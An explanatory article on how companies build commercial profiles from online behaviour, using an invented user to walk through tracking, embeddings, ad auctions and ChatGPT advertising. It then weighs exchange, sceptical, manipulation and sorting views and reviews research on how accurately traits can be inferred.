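# Commercial profiling from online behaviour: targeting, manipulation, social scoring and the safeguards against them

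## How online behaviour becomes a profile

Commercial profiling means estimating what people want and what they are like from records of what they do. A company collects someone's posts, clicks, viewing, purchases and, increasingly, chatbot conversations. Software analyses these records, and the company uses the resulting estimates to choose an advertisement, word a message, set a price or assign a score. Advertising is the most familiar use, and it pays for free social networks, search engines and video sites.

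The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, interests, reliability or movements. The definition covers any automated method, from a spreadsheet formula that flags customers who may miss a payment to a neural network that picks the next video.

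Profiling starts with the behavioural stream, the time-ordered record of what a person posts, views, clicks, buys or types. A company may use it to estimate an inferred trait, a characteristic the person never stated, such as personality, health or political leaning. Companies often skip this step because they need only an interest model to sell advertisements. This model uses the stream to keep updating an estimate of what the person will respond to next. It can steer gambling advertisements to someone even if no database labels them a gambler.

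The steps are easiest to see in the case of one person, Dana. She and her figures are invented, but real advertising systems perform every step.

### Collecting the stream

Four weeks ago Dana took up running and wrote ten posts about it on a social platform. Then she lost interest, and yesterday she watched four videos about sports betting. Because she is signed in, the platform logs her posts and views directly. It also logs things she would hardly think of as actions, such as which videos she skipped and how long she paused over a photograph.

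Her activity elsewhere reaches the platform through trackers. The usual tracker is a pixel, a fragment of the platform's code that a shop or a betting site places in its own pages. When Dana's browser loads such a page, the code sends the platform the page's address, the time and an identifier, for instance a cookie or a scrambled form of her email address. Businesses can also send the same information from their own servers, which works even if her browser blocks the pixel. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has both routes for its young advertising business. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), names a Pixel and a Conversions API among its tools for measuring and optimising campaigns. (A conversion is the purchase or sign-up that an advertiser hopes for.)

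Data brokers add to the profile by selling records about people who are not their customers, which they gather from loyalty schemes, apps, public registers and other brokers. A broker's file on Dana might add an income band and a recent house move. Companies match such records using shared identifiers. If she gave the same email address to a shop, a broker's supplier and the platform, all three can line up their records of her. LiveRamp specialises in this kind of matching between companies. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists it, with the similar firms Hightouch and Tealium, as a channel through which advertisers send sales data to ChatGPT Ads. Osmundson (2026), in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*, relays a report that LiveRamp will also help advertisers target their own customers there.

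### Turning actions into numbers

The platform has to compare Dana with millions of items, which is hard to do with a log of posts and videos, so it converts both people and items into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a person or item a position in a shared space, where people are closer to the items they are more likely to be interested in. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A pure fitness item is at (1, 0), a pure gambling item is at (0, 1), and an article about betting on marathons might be at (0.5, 0.5). A model learns these positions from very large logs of past behaviour, adjusting the numbers until people end up near the things they went on to click. The resulting dimensions usually have no names.

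In the simplest scheme, Dana's position is an average of the items in her stream, with recent ones counting for more. A half-life sets how fast old behaviour fades. If it is seven days, an action counts for 1 when it happens, 0.5 after a week and 0.25 after two weeks. In general, an action that is d days old has a weight of 0.5^(d/7).

The ten fitness posts she wrote are 28 days old, which is four half-lives, so each weighs 0.0625 and together they weigh 0.63. The four gambling videos she watched in one evening are one day old, so each weighs about 0.906 and together they weigh 3.62. Gambling therefore makes up 3.62 out of 4.25, or about 85%, of her profile, which is now roughly (0.15, 0.85).

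If Dana now stays away for a fortnight, both weights shrink by the same factor, so her profile is still 85% gambling when she returns. She can change that share only through new behaviour. Three fitness posts today would make the two interests almost equal, with fitness at 3.63 and gambling at 3.62. The half-life the engineers choose matters as much as anything she does. At 28 days instead of seven, the fitness posts would weigh 5 and the gambling videos 3.9, so gambling would make up 44% of the profile.

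Working systems seldom apply one fixed half-life to everybody, and many learn from the order of actions as well as their age. BERT4Rec, a recommender that researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba published in 2019, treats a person's history much as a language model treats a sentence. During training, it learns to predict hidden items in the history from the items around them. Given enough histories, a model of this type can learn that running posts followed by betting videos predict something different from the same items in the opposite order.

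### Profiles in words

Neither Dana nor the marketer who relies on it could read a list of several hundred numbers. Large language models have made it easy to produce a profile in ordinary sentences instead. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer puts a person's viewing, purchase and browsing history into a prompt, and the model writes a description that can cover personality, location and interests. Other software then uses the description to recommend products or predict ratings. Among the research systems the paper reviews, ONCE and GENRE extract topics and regions of interest from browsing histories, while LGIR completes people's CVs by combining what they wrote about themselves with traits it infers from their behaviour.

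Dana's profile might describe her as a keen runner until last month who is now interested in sports betting, active late in the evening and possibly short of money. Her stream does not really support the last item. A language model will produce such a guess as fluently as the rest, and how often these guesses are right has to be measured.

A stranger can try to profile someone without a platform's private logs, using only a username and a language model with web access. Alizadeh and colleagues gave such models account names on X, formerly Twitter, and asked for each owner's age group, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. They tested the models on fictional accounts they had created, each with thirty posts that a model had written to fit a persona, and on the accounts of 1,384 people who had stated their characteristics in an earlier survey. GPT-4o, o3 and a browsing version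 of Llama 3 all tried to look up the fictional accounts and never refused. X suspended 21 of the 48 fictional accounts during the study, leaving 27 for analysis.

Numbers are quick to compare, so platforms use them to sift millions of candidates in the moment before a page loads. Sentences are easier to move between companies and tools, and a copywriter can work from them. Dana could also spot a mistake in them if she were shown them.

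### The auction

When Dana opens the app and an advertising space comes up, the platform auctions it. The platform multiplies each bid by the response it predicts from Dana and ranks the advertisers by the result, so the highest bid does not always win. Google adopted this kind of rule for search advertising in 2002. The rule makes commercial sense because an advertiser who pays per click brings in nothing if nobody clicks.

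Suppose a sportswear shop bids $2.00 per click and a betting company bids $0.80. The platform predicts a 0.5% chance that Dana clicks on the shoe advertisement and a 2% chance that she clicks on the betting one. Showing her the shoe advertisement is worth $2.00 × 0.005 = $0.010 to the platform, and showing her the betting advertisement is worth $0.80 × 0.02 = $0.016, so the betting company wins with less than half the shop's bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only enough to match the runner-up's value per showing, so a click from Dana would cost the betting company $0.50.

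A neighbour with no interest in gambling might have a predicted 0.2% chance of clicking on the betting advertisement. The same $0.80 bid is then worth $0.0016 per showing, and the shoe advertisement wins easily. Both people belong to the audience that the betting company allowed, which might be as broad as all adults in one country. Within that audience, the platform chose to show the betting advertisement to the person whose recent behaviour suggests an interest in betting. This choice by the platform is called ad delivery.

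An ad system can single out vulnerable people without anyone asking it to. If Dana has a gambling problem, the problem itself raises her predicted response to gambling ads, so bids to show her those ads rank higher, even though no one has recorded a diagnosis or means her harm. If she clicks, the click is added to her behavioural record at full weight and raises the next prediction. The same formula shows fishing tackle ads to anglers, which is what everyone involved wants, and it does not distinguish between the two cases.

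Advertisers increasingly leave the choice of audience entirely to the platform. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes Performance Max, a type of campaign that both Google and Microsoft offer, in which the advertiser supplies goals, a budget and creative material, and the platform's software does the bidding and delivery. On ChatGPT, advertisers can optimise a campaign for views, clicks or conversions, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. If the advertiser chooses conversions, the system looks for people who are likely to buy, and these may include people who find it hard to stop buying.

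### Audience lists and lookalikes

An advertiser can target its existing customers by uploading an audience list, a file of email addresses, phone numbers or device identifiers that the platform matches to accounts. Either side may hash the entries before matching, which means running each one through a function that turns it into a fixed string of characters. The original entry is hard to recover from the string, so hashing keeps the list from casual readers. But the same address always gives the same string, so the platform can still find matches by hashing its own users' addresses.

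According to the trade news site PPC Land, a brand can use the lists to exclude people who have already bought, or to target people who showed an interest but did not buy. PPC Land reports a limit of five million identifiers per upload in ChatGPT.

A lookalike audience extends such a list to strangers. The advertiser supplies a seed list, say its ten thousand best customers. The platform locates those people in its embedding space, or trains a model to distinguish them from other users, and then picks the users who resemble them most. The advertiser never learns what the resemblance consists of. A casino that uploads its heaviest spenders will get people who behave like heavy spenders, and neither the casino nor the platform has to specify what they have in common. Facebook added lookalikes soon after it introduced customer lists. ChatGPT did not offer them when PPC Land reported on the launch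 of its customer lists in 2026.

### Advertising inside ChatGPT

Contextual advertising chooses an advertisement based on the page or conversation now on screen, without a profile of the person. An article on marathons might carry advertisements for running shoes, whoever is reading it. Profile-based advertising chooses based on what is recorded about the reader, so Dana may see betting offers beside the same article.

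OpenAI explains in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT's system uses the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, context from the person's wider use of ChatGPT. Qiu and Mei note that this wider context includes past chats and earlier responses to advertisements.

OpenAI described how ChatGPT selects advertisements in an engineering account published on October 21, 2026, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, and EconoTimes explained the system the next day. Software converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then searches an index for closely matching advertisements. A language model fine-tuned for the task uses the chat to select candidates. Checks then assess their eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and filters apply targeting rules, policy and budgets. An auction tool,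 separate from the language model, sets the placement and price. A final check can remove an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral sentence to introduce the remaining advertisement, which appears below the answer.

OpenAI runs all of this separately from the model that writes the answer, and it maintains that advertisements do not influence answers. On its help page, OpenAI describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price, the same general type as the auction for Dana's attention, but does not give the formula. It suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Agencies and outside software can manage an advertiser's budget and bids, but when OpenAI opened the system to more buyers, it said that "OpenAI's ads system controls all delivery decisions."

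For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), the technology news site 404 Media tested ChatGPT's advertising system by buying two advertisements, both of which warned readers that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats. The order form asked for "context hints", a description of the conversations in which the advertisement would be relevant. 404 Media asked to reach people searching for topics related to privacy, ChatGPT's privacy and current technology. The hints guide the matching but do not guarantee any particular placement.

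The form also offered audience lists, which advertisers can build from raw or hashed emails and phone numbers or from Android advertising identifiers. An advertiser can target a list only if at least 25,000 of its entries match ChatGPT users. A list with fewer matches can only be used to exclude people from a campaign. This threshold makes it hard to single out an individual, but an advertiser with a large enough file on a sensitive group could still reach that group. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours. It did not answer when Cox asked whether it hashes raw addresses on upload, as Meta does.

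OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT to people on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. It shows none to Plus, Pro or business subscribers, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and it says its safeguards keep advertisements away from sensitive conversations. Advertising began in the United States in February 2026. By August 31 it had reached an annualised $1 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of advertisers, and by late October it covered 89 countries. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's reach at 1.2 billion people a week. The company is also testing Sponsored Agents, introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September, which let someone who clicks an advertisement continue chatting with an agent sponsored by a business.

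Targeting by context is closer to profiling in a chatbot than on a web page. Someone reading an article on debt may only be curious about the subject, but someone discussing debt with a chatbot may disclose the sum, the creditor and the reason. An advertisement based only on the current chat can therefore still use detailed personal information. The context can also become part of a profile held by the advertiser. Advertisers may add tracking parameters to the links in their ChatGPT advertisements, and these reach the advertiser's site when a user clicks. A lender with a separate group of advertisements for each type of conversation could guess from the link alone what a visitor had probably been discussing, and record the guess.

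### Meta and the other assistants

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise what they see across its services, starting that December. In the company's example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may later see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Dana's chats with Meta AI would therefore be another input to her stream in the pipeline. Meta has not disclosed any paid placement inside the chat, so she could ask about betting odds, see no advertisement there, and later see one from the betting company on Instagram, with nothing on the screen connecting the two.

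Qiu and Mei compared the official positions of the main assistants as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Paid advertisements | What goes into choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled, below the answer | The current chat; past chats and ad interactions if personalisation is on |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, with an "ad voice" that explains the connection | The whole conversation in the session |
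| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries within the overview | Google's existing auction and its signals |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Chats may shape advertisements on Meta's other services |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None | Not applicable |

### What companies do with the profile

A company that can predict a person's responses can use those predictions in three broad ways. One is advertising, as in Dana's case, where the profile determines who sees which offer.

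Influence goes further, because the profile also shapes the message. A personality-matched message is written or chosen to suit the recipient's inferred personality, whether to win a sale or a vote. Qiu and Mei distinguish four depths of commercial influence in AI systems: mentioning a product, framing a subject so that a category of product looks attractive, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping preferences over the long run. They measure influence as the probability that a person ends up with the product when someone intervenes, minus the probability that the same person would have done so anyway. If Dana had a 2% chance of opening a betting account without a message written for her and a 3% chance with it, the influence is one percentage point. They found no publicly documented commercial system that auctions places inside a chatbot's generated text, though researchers have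 proposed several designs.

Scoring gives a person a rating or rank that an institution acts on. An insurer or lender may use it to sort applicants, and a shop may use it to decide who gets a discount, which is a form of personalised pricing. It becomes social scoring when the rating draws on social behaviour or personal characteristics and leads to worse treatment in unrelated matters, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A wrong guess about Dana's interests could lead a lender to refuse her a loan if it feeds into a score, whereas in advertising it would only show her an irrelevant advertisement.

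## Four views of commercial profiling

People who agree on how the betting advertisement reached Dana still disagree about whether anything went wrong. The advertising industry sees a fair exchange, in which relevant advertisements pay for the app she was using. Sceptics suspect that the platform knows much less about her than it led the betting company to believe. Critics of manipulation object that the system found a weakness and exploited it without her noticing. Others object to an earlier step, when software drew conclusions about her that she never agreed to. Those conclusions can determine what companies offer her even if no advertisement changes her mind.

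### The exchange view

Readers get a news site, a search engine or an email account without paying, and the provider earns money by showing them advertisements. IAB Europe, the trade association of Europe's digital advertising industry, calls this a "value exchange". A shoe shop will pay more to reach someone who has just taken up running than to reach a passer-by, so a site that knows something about its readers can earn the same income from fewer advertisements. The law firm Osborne Clarke's summary of IAB Europe's policy paper also lists benefits to readers, including the chance to discover a wide choice of products at competitive prices.

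The argument is most appealing when applied to small businesses. Suppose a physiotherapist in Dana's town has $200 to spend on finding injured runners. A newspaper advertisement would mostly reach people who never run. At $2 a click, she can buy a hundred visits to her website through ads aimed at local people who post about running. TechBuzz Ireland's *Personalised Digital Advertising* reports a Google-commissioned survey of more than 4,200 small and medium-sized firms in the EU, in which 76% of the small businesses said that personalised advertising lets them compete with larger ones.

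OpenAI says that advertising helps pay for the free version of ChatGPT, and that small and medium-sized businesses have become a "material share" of its advertising business since it opened a self-service tool for buying advertisements in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the tool matters most to firms that cannot afford a big agency, and that OpenAI aims to reach $100 billion in yearly advertising revenue by 2030. As evidence that the advertisements work, OpenAI cites an online shop that took in three times what it spent on them over 28 days, but this figure doesn't show how many of the customers would have bought anyway.

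Defenders of the exchange accept that abuses happen and want regulators to tackle the abuses with existing laws. The immediate dispute is over the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026. More than a year earlier, IAB Europe (2025) and other groups of advertisers, agencies, publishers and intermediaries had written to two commissioners. According to PPC Land, the coalition argued that EU rules on privacy, online platforms and unfair commercial practices already cover personalised advertising, and that another layer would only overlap with them. IAB Europe asked for guidance first and then for enforcement aimed at "harmful or intentional practices". Meta (2026) went further, asking the Commission in a submission to halt all new digital legislation until it had reviewed and reformed the existing rules. The company pointed to products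 it had delayed, features it had limited and services it had never launched in Europe. SME Europe, which speaks for small firms, concedes that worries about manipulative design and opaque consent are real, and would deal with them by enforcing the EU's law on online platforms.

All of these organisations earn money from targeted advertising or speak for firms that rely on it. A survey of businesses that buy advertisements also records only their opinion of what they bought. The argument could still be right. Its weak point is the word "exchange", because a fair exchange needs both parties to know roughly what each is giving up. Dana knows that she gets the app free in return for looking at advertisements, but not that software has marked her as possibly short of money, so she cannot have weighed that against free videos.

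IAB Europe's answer is consent. It says the industry's technical standard for consent requests makes it easier for people to refuse personalised advertising or change their minds. It also opposes rules that would take consent out of the direct relationship between a site and its users, arguing that publishers, especially small ones, could then no longer explain to readers what the advertising pays for. In an IAB Europe survey summarised in Mobile Marketing Reads' *EU consumers prefer personal touch*, 59% thought that losing the services advertising pays for would damage society. But people can value free email without having agreed to everything the provider infers from it.

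### The sceptical view

Tim Hwang, a writer and researcher who once worked on AI policy at Google, thinks advertisers are the ones getting a bad deal. In *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) he compares online advertising with the American mortgage market before 2008, when investors paid high prices for bundles of loans whose quality they could not inspect. An advertiser today buys millions of ad impressions through automated auctions and often has little idea where its ads appear.

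*The Fragility of Digital Advertising and the Future of the Attention Economy*, an essay on Hwang's case from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes problems with the advertising being sold. Click farms use scripts or paid workers to generate clicks without any interest in the product. In domain spoofing, a seller passes off space on an obscure site as space on a well-known one. Intermediaries take about half the money. The companies best placed to expose these problems profit from selling advertising. Hwang, who calls the whole system "bunk", writes in a line quoted by Publishers Weekly that this gives them "systemic incentives to oversell the value and price of advertising inventory".

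The profiles may be inaccurate. CSIS mentions a study in which advertising platforms tried to identify Australian men aged 25 to 44 and did slightly worse than random guessing. Even an accurate profile can waste money, because the response the auction predicts from Dana is not the same as the response the advertisement causes. Someone who has searched for running shoes all week is very likely to buy a pair, and may need no advertisement. If the system finds enough people like that, the campaign will look successful even if the advertisement had no effect. Sceptics cite Procter & Gamble, the household-goods company, which cut $200 million from its digital advertising in 2018 and grew faster the next year. This is only suggestive, because many other things affect a company's sales.

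Critics of the technology industry face the same suspicion. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes sellers' claims about a technology at face value and turns them into warnings. The novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow applied the idea to Facebook. The company tells advertisers that its data and machine learning can get a message past people's critical faculties. Doctorow (2021) pointed out in *Facebook thrives on criticism of "disinformation"* that its opponents say disinformation works in the same way. That accusation also endorses Facebook's claims to advertisers, and anyone who doubts that the advertisements work ought to doubt that the disinformation campaigns do.

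Doctorow gives an alternative account in his short book *How to destroy surveillance capitalism* (2020). He notes that sales literature is poor evidence of what a product does, and attributes the big platforms' power to three ordinary things: segmenting, deception and domination. Segmenting means finding people who are already receptive, as nappy companies do when they hand out samples near maternity wards. Political campaigns do it too, and finding people who secretly agree with you is much easier than changing anyone's mind. In deception, a fraudulent lender can use targeting to find desperate and inexperienced borrowers, but the fraud then works as frauds always have. As an example of domination, if Google ranked a page with the wrong length for the Brooklyn Bridge at the top of its results, most people would believe it because nearly everyone looks there first.

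Doctorow therefore sees surveillance as a symptom of monopoly and proposes breaking the companies up. He distrusts rules that make large platforms police themselves, because only the largest can afford to comply, which protects them from competitors.

Six years on, the crash that Hwang's comparison implied has not happened. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell found him persuasive on wasted budgets but worried that he was "shouting into the void", and a 2026 essay about the Italian edition is titled *Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst*. Advertisers have kept buying, most recently in ChatGPT. Doctorow had already argued that high sales may reflect a popular delusion or a lack of alternatives. If he is right, revenue cannot settle the argument either way. Only experiments that withhold advertisements from a comparable group of people can do that. CSIS grants that some campaigns work,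 particularly on Google and Facebook, and particularly when they do what the industry says advertising is for and tell people about a product, place or price they had not known about.

### The manipulation view

Lawyers and economists have long known that sellers exploit quirks of judgement that most people share, such as reading $9.99 as nine dollars and something. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that a firm which watches its customers individually no longer has to rely on shared quirks. It can test versions of a pitch to learn which one works on whom. It can also use small nudges to get people to reveal more than they meant to, then use what they revealed to design better nudges, a practice Calo called disclosure ratcheting. He expected firms to be able to "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born". He saw this as a problem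 because the firm's interests differ from the customer's.

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, makes the largest claim. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) she argues that companies collected more data about behaviour than they needed to run their services, then turned the surplus into predictions to sell. She argues that the surest way to make those predictions accurate is to steer people towards the predicted behaviour. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which players walk around looking for virtual creatures. Its maker charged businesses for the visitors that the game brought to their doors. She writes that such systems "effectively exile persons from their own behavior", a claim that Doctorow quotes and disputes.

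In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the philosophers Daniel Susser and Beate Roessler and the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum define which influences count as manipulative, a question that Calo's concern about interests and Zuboff's about power leave open. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer shoppers come in the evening and that staying would earn them commission, or if she offers overtime pay, because she openly gives them a reason and leaves the choice to them. She coerces them if she threatens to sack anyone who goes home. This removes every acceptable option but one, yet they understand what is happening and could explain it afterwards. She manipulates them if she makes the same threat without the power to sack anybody, since they then decide on the basis of something she has secretly distorted.

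On this definition, manipulation is intentional, hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The person is unaware of the influence, or the manipulator has undermined the ordinary assumptions that would have revealed it. A manipulator can lie, but can also time or frame a true statement to exploit a fear or a habit of thought. Online, the three features to look for are that the influence is hidden, that it exploits a vulnerability in how the person decides, and that it is aimed at that person. Only the first is strictly necessary. Exploiting a vulnerability is how the hidden influence works, and close targeting makes it more effective and more worrying.

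Susser and colleagues use two examples to distinguish manipulation from temptation. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. They are tempting him but not manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing and resist. In the second, friends who know that he worries about his weight fill his social media feed with articles about the calories in alcohol, and he decides to stay sober without learning of the plot. They have manipulated him, even though he is better off. Unlike Calo, Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to act for reasons he recognises as his own, and that this harm can occur when nobody's interests suffer.

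Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped to develop the theory of nudges, doubts that manipulation can be defined as hidden influence. Nobody knows every influence on their choices, he argues, and a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that people do not need to know the psychology, because they can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. If alcohol companies had secretly bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would have been hidden in the relevant sense. Other philosophers offer examples of open manipulation, such as a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who sees the guilt trip has either given in to coercion or acted for a bad reason. That answer seems too quick, because people who knowingly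 give in to a guilt trip often feel manipulated, and a definition that excludes them is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning.

A clear case involves Facebook. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked strategy document. According to the newspaper, the document described how the company could tell from posts, pictures and activity when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure", and how advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to show marketers how people express themselves, not to target anyone. If a company used the data as the newspaper described, all three features would be present. A teenager would have no idea why the advertisement had appeared at that moment. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that the practice is manipulative, and leave open only whether Facebook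 engaged in it.

Uber's messages to its drivers are harder to judge. When a driver tried to log off, the app might show that she was $10 away from making $330. The figure was arbitrary, and it played on people's well-documented tendency to keep going until they reach a goal. Many drivers would call this manipulative, but Susser and colleagues conclude that it is not, because the pressure is visible and much the same for everyone. They would change their minds if Uber had timed the messages for moments of desperation, for instance by matching the goal to a driver's upcoming bills, because Uber would then be using hidden knowledge about her, even if the screen looked almost the same.

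Dana's betting advertisement is harder still to classify. If she has a gambling problem, it exploits a vulnerability, and it reaches her because of her own recent behaviour. A label identifies it as an advertisement but doesn't explain why she is seeing it, so the influence is at least partly hidden. But the definition requires intention, and nobody involved in the auction set out to find a person who struggles to stop gambling. A defender of the definition could say that the intention arises later, once the operator learns what its system does and leaves it running. A rival definition treats manipulation as careless influence, whether hidden or open, which would cover both the auction and the guilt trip, along with a great deal of ordinary advertising.

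The definition also determines what evidence would count against this view. An attempt counts as manipulation only if it affects how someone decides. This is hard to establish from outside, so the authors judge practices by their design. They condemn Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that tried to match political messages to voters' personalities, while admitting that nobody knows how well its methods worked. They add that people can be victims of manipulation even if they would have made the same choice anyway, because manipulation interferes with how they choose. Experiments that find small effects on behaviour therefore count against Zuboff's picture of near-irresistible systems. They make the objection to covert practices less urgent but do not refute it.

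### The sorting view

Oscar Gandy, an American communication scholar, wrote about commercial profiling before most people had used the web. In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) he described how institutions identify people, classify them and assess their likely value, then use the result to control access to goods and services. He compared this to triage, the sorting of patients by who will benefit from treatment. Institutions can do this without persuading anyone. For example, a bank may never mention its best mortgage to people in a low-value class, who then have no decision about it for the bank to influence.

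Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, focus on the inferences that make sorting possible. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) argues that data protection law gives people fairly good control over the data they hand over but much weaker control over what companies infer from it. Dana agreed, in some sense, to let the platform record which videos she watched, but she neither supplied the inference that she may be short of money nor had a chance to correct it. Some inferences also cannot be checked at all. She could prove that a recorded address was wrong, but it is hard to see what would disprove a prediction that she will be an unreliable customer. The paper proposes a legal right that would oblige companies to justify certain high-risk inferences.

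This objection holds whether the software's inference is right or wrong. A correct inference about an illness or a pregnancy reveals something the person had chosen to keep private, while a wrong one leads an institution to treat her as somebody else. She is unlikely to find out in either case, because she sees only the offer that the system selected for her.

The point about agreement applies especially to chatbots. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) warned that chat logs contain highly personal material, such as questions about health, that advertisers would find valuable. OpenAI had indicated at the time that it was not interested in putting advertisements into ChatGPT, but the campaign group advised readers to be sceptical. ChatGPT began showing advertisements fifteen months later. People who confided in the chatbot in 2024 could not have known that OpenAI would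 build an advertising business around conversations like theirs, although it now lets them switch personalisation off.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, adds that the people who most need protection are hard to define in advance. Consumer law has traditionally separated the average consumer from vulnerable groups. Writing for EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that online vulnerability depends on the situation. Money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can infer these states and adapt to them. The article criticises the proposed Digital Fairness Act for leaving people to defend themselves, for example by requiring most companies to let users turn off compulsive features such as autoplay, rather than requiring those features to be off by default.

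The case against profiling faces a serious objection. Shopkeepers have always sized up their customers, and bank managers judged applicants by their shoes. Sorting can also help the people it favours, including careful borrowers whom a cruder system would have treated like everyone else. Most wrong guesses, such as an irrelevant advertisement for fishing tackle, do no harm. A complaint against every inference would therefore also condemn harmless and useful ones. The case is strongest where the inference concerns something sensitive or the result decides access to credit, work or housing. In those areas, an automated mistake can also be harder to escape. An applicant whom one bank manager misjudged could try another bank, but if several lenders buy the same score, she will meet the same mistake at each of them.

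### Which views can be true together

The sceptics and the critics of sorting do not contradict each other, although they often take opposite sides in public arguments. Inaccurate profiles should reassure only people whose sole worry is that profiling works too well. Suppose software flags people as short of money and is wrong about four in ten of those it flags. An advertiser paying extra to reach such people would waste much of the budget, as Hwang would expect. A lender using the same flag would turn away or overcharge solvent people, and a less accurate flag would affect more of them.

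Doctorow holds both positions. *Ad-tech targeting is an existential threat*, a 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic, describes data brokers offering audiences of people in recovery from opioid addiction. Someone could use such a list to advertise a fake clinic. "I haven't brainwashed you", he writes in the voice of the fraudster, "I've just tricked you". The trick needs a list that identifies these people somewhat better than chance and a message that some desperate people will believe.

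The sceptics conflict with some critics of manipulation more than others. If advertisements rarely change what people do, Zuboff is wrong about the present, but Susser and colleagues could accept the finding and still object to a company that looks for moments when people are distressed. The evidence is also awkward for defenders of the exchange view, who need advertising to work well enough to pay for the internet without threatening anyone's judgement. Their position is consistent if advertisements mainly inform people about things they already want, but it is much harder to defend for products such as gambling, where the most responsive customers may be the ones who are losing control.

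The deepest disagreement is between the defenders of the exchange and the critics of sorting, and no experiment on advertising can resolve it. They differ on whether agreeing to a service covers the conclusions that a company later draws. Much else in the dispute can be measured, and the views lead to different expectations:

| | Exchange | Sceptical | Manipulation | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
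| **Accuracy of profiles** | Good enough to make advertisements relevant | Poor, and often not worth the price | Good enough to find weak moments | Uneven; people suffer from right and wrong guesses alike |
| **Influence on behaviour** | Useful but modest: people discover things they want | Small; many buyers would have bought anyway | Large for Zuboff; for Susser and colleagues, wrong even where small | Beside the point, since sorting works without persuasion |
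| **Harm** | Occasional abuses by bad actors | Wasted budgets and fraud; for Doctorow, also monopoly and targeted scams | Lost control over one's own decisions, worst for people in distress | Worse offers and refusals, often for people already at a disadvantage |
| **Consent** | Works if sites can explain the bargain | Settles little, because the sales claims are unreliable | Cannot cure an influence that people do not notice | Covers what people disclose, not what companies conclude |
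| **Cost of limits** | High: fewer free services, and small firms lose customers | Low for advertisers, high for platforms and intermediaries | Worth paying, since the lost income came from exploiting people | Modest if limits fall on sensitive inferences and important decisions |

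## How accurately interests and traits can be inferred

Advertising platforms seldom publish how often their guesses about people are right. Most of the evidence comes from academics who tested models on data from people whose characteristics they already knew. A few others tested the ready-made audiences that data brokers sell. The academic models were far more accurate than the commercial data, partly because the tests included different people.

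### Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app. The app offered psychological tests and let people share their profiles and their Likes, the endorsements they had given to bands, brands, films and jokes. The study used a grid with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 wherever a person had liked something. A standard technique compressed each row to 100 numbers, much like the embeddings that put Dana close to gambling items. Simple regression models then learned how those numbers related to traits such as age and politics. The models trained on nine-tenths of the people and predicted the traits of the rest, and the groups rotated until everyone's traits had been predicted once.

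The researchers reported that their model told gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. This does not mean that it labelled 88 men in every 100 correctly. The figure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one gay man and one straight man at random and compare the scores the model gives them. In 88 such pairs out of 100, the gay man has the higher score. A model that knew nothing would manage 50. (The curve plots the share of gay men that a model catches against the share of straight men it flags by mistake, as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under it comes to the same number.)

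On this measure the model scored 95% for telling Black from white Americans, 93% for men from women, 85% for Democrats from Republicans and 82% for Christians from Muslims. It scored between 65% and 73% for relationship status and for smoking, drinking and drug use. Its lowest score was 60%, for whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on Likes for popular things weakly associated with being gay, such as Britney Spears. Liking thunderstorms and curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Someone who wanted to hide a trait would therefore have trouble knowing which Likes to avoid.

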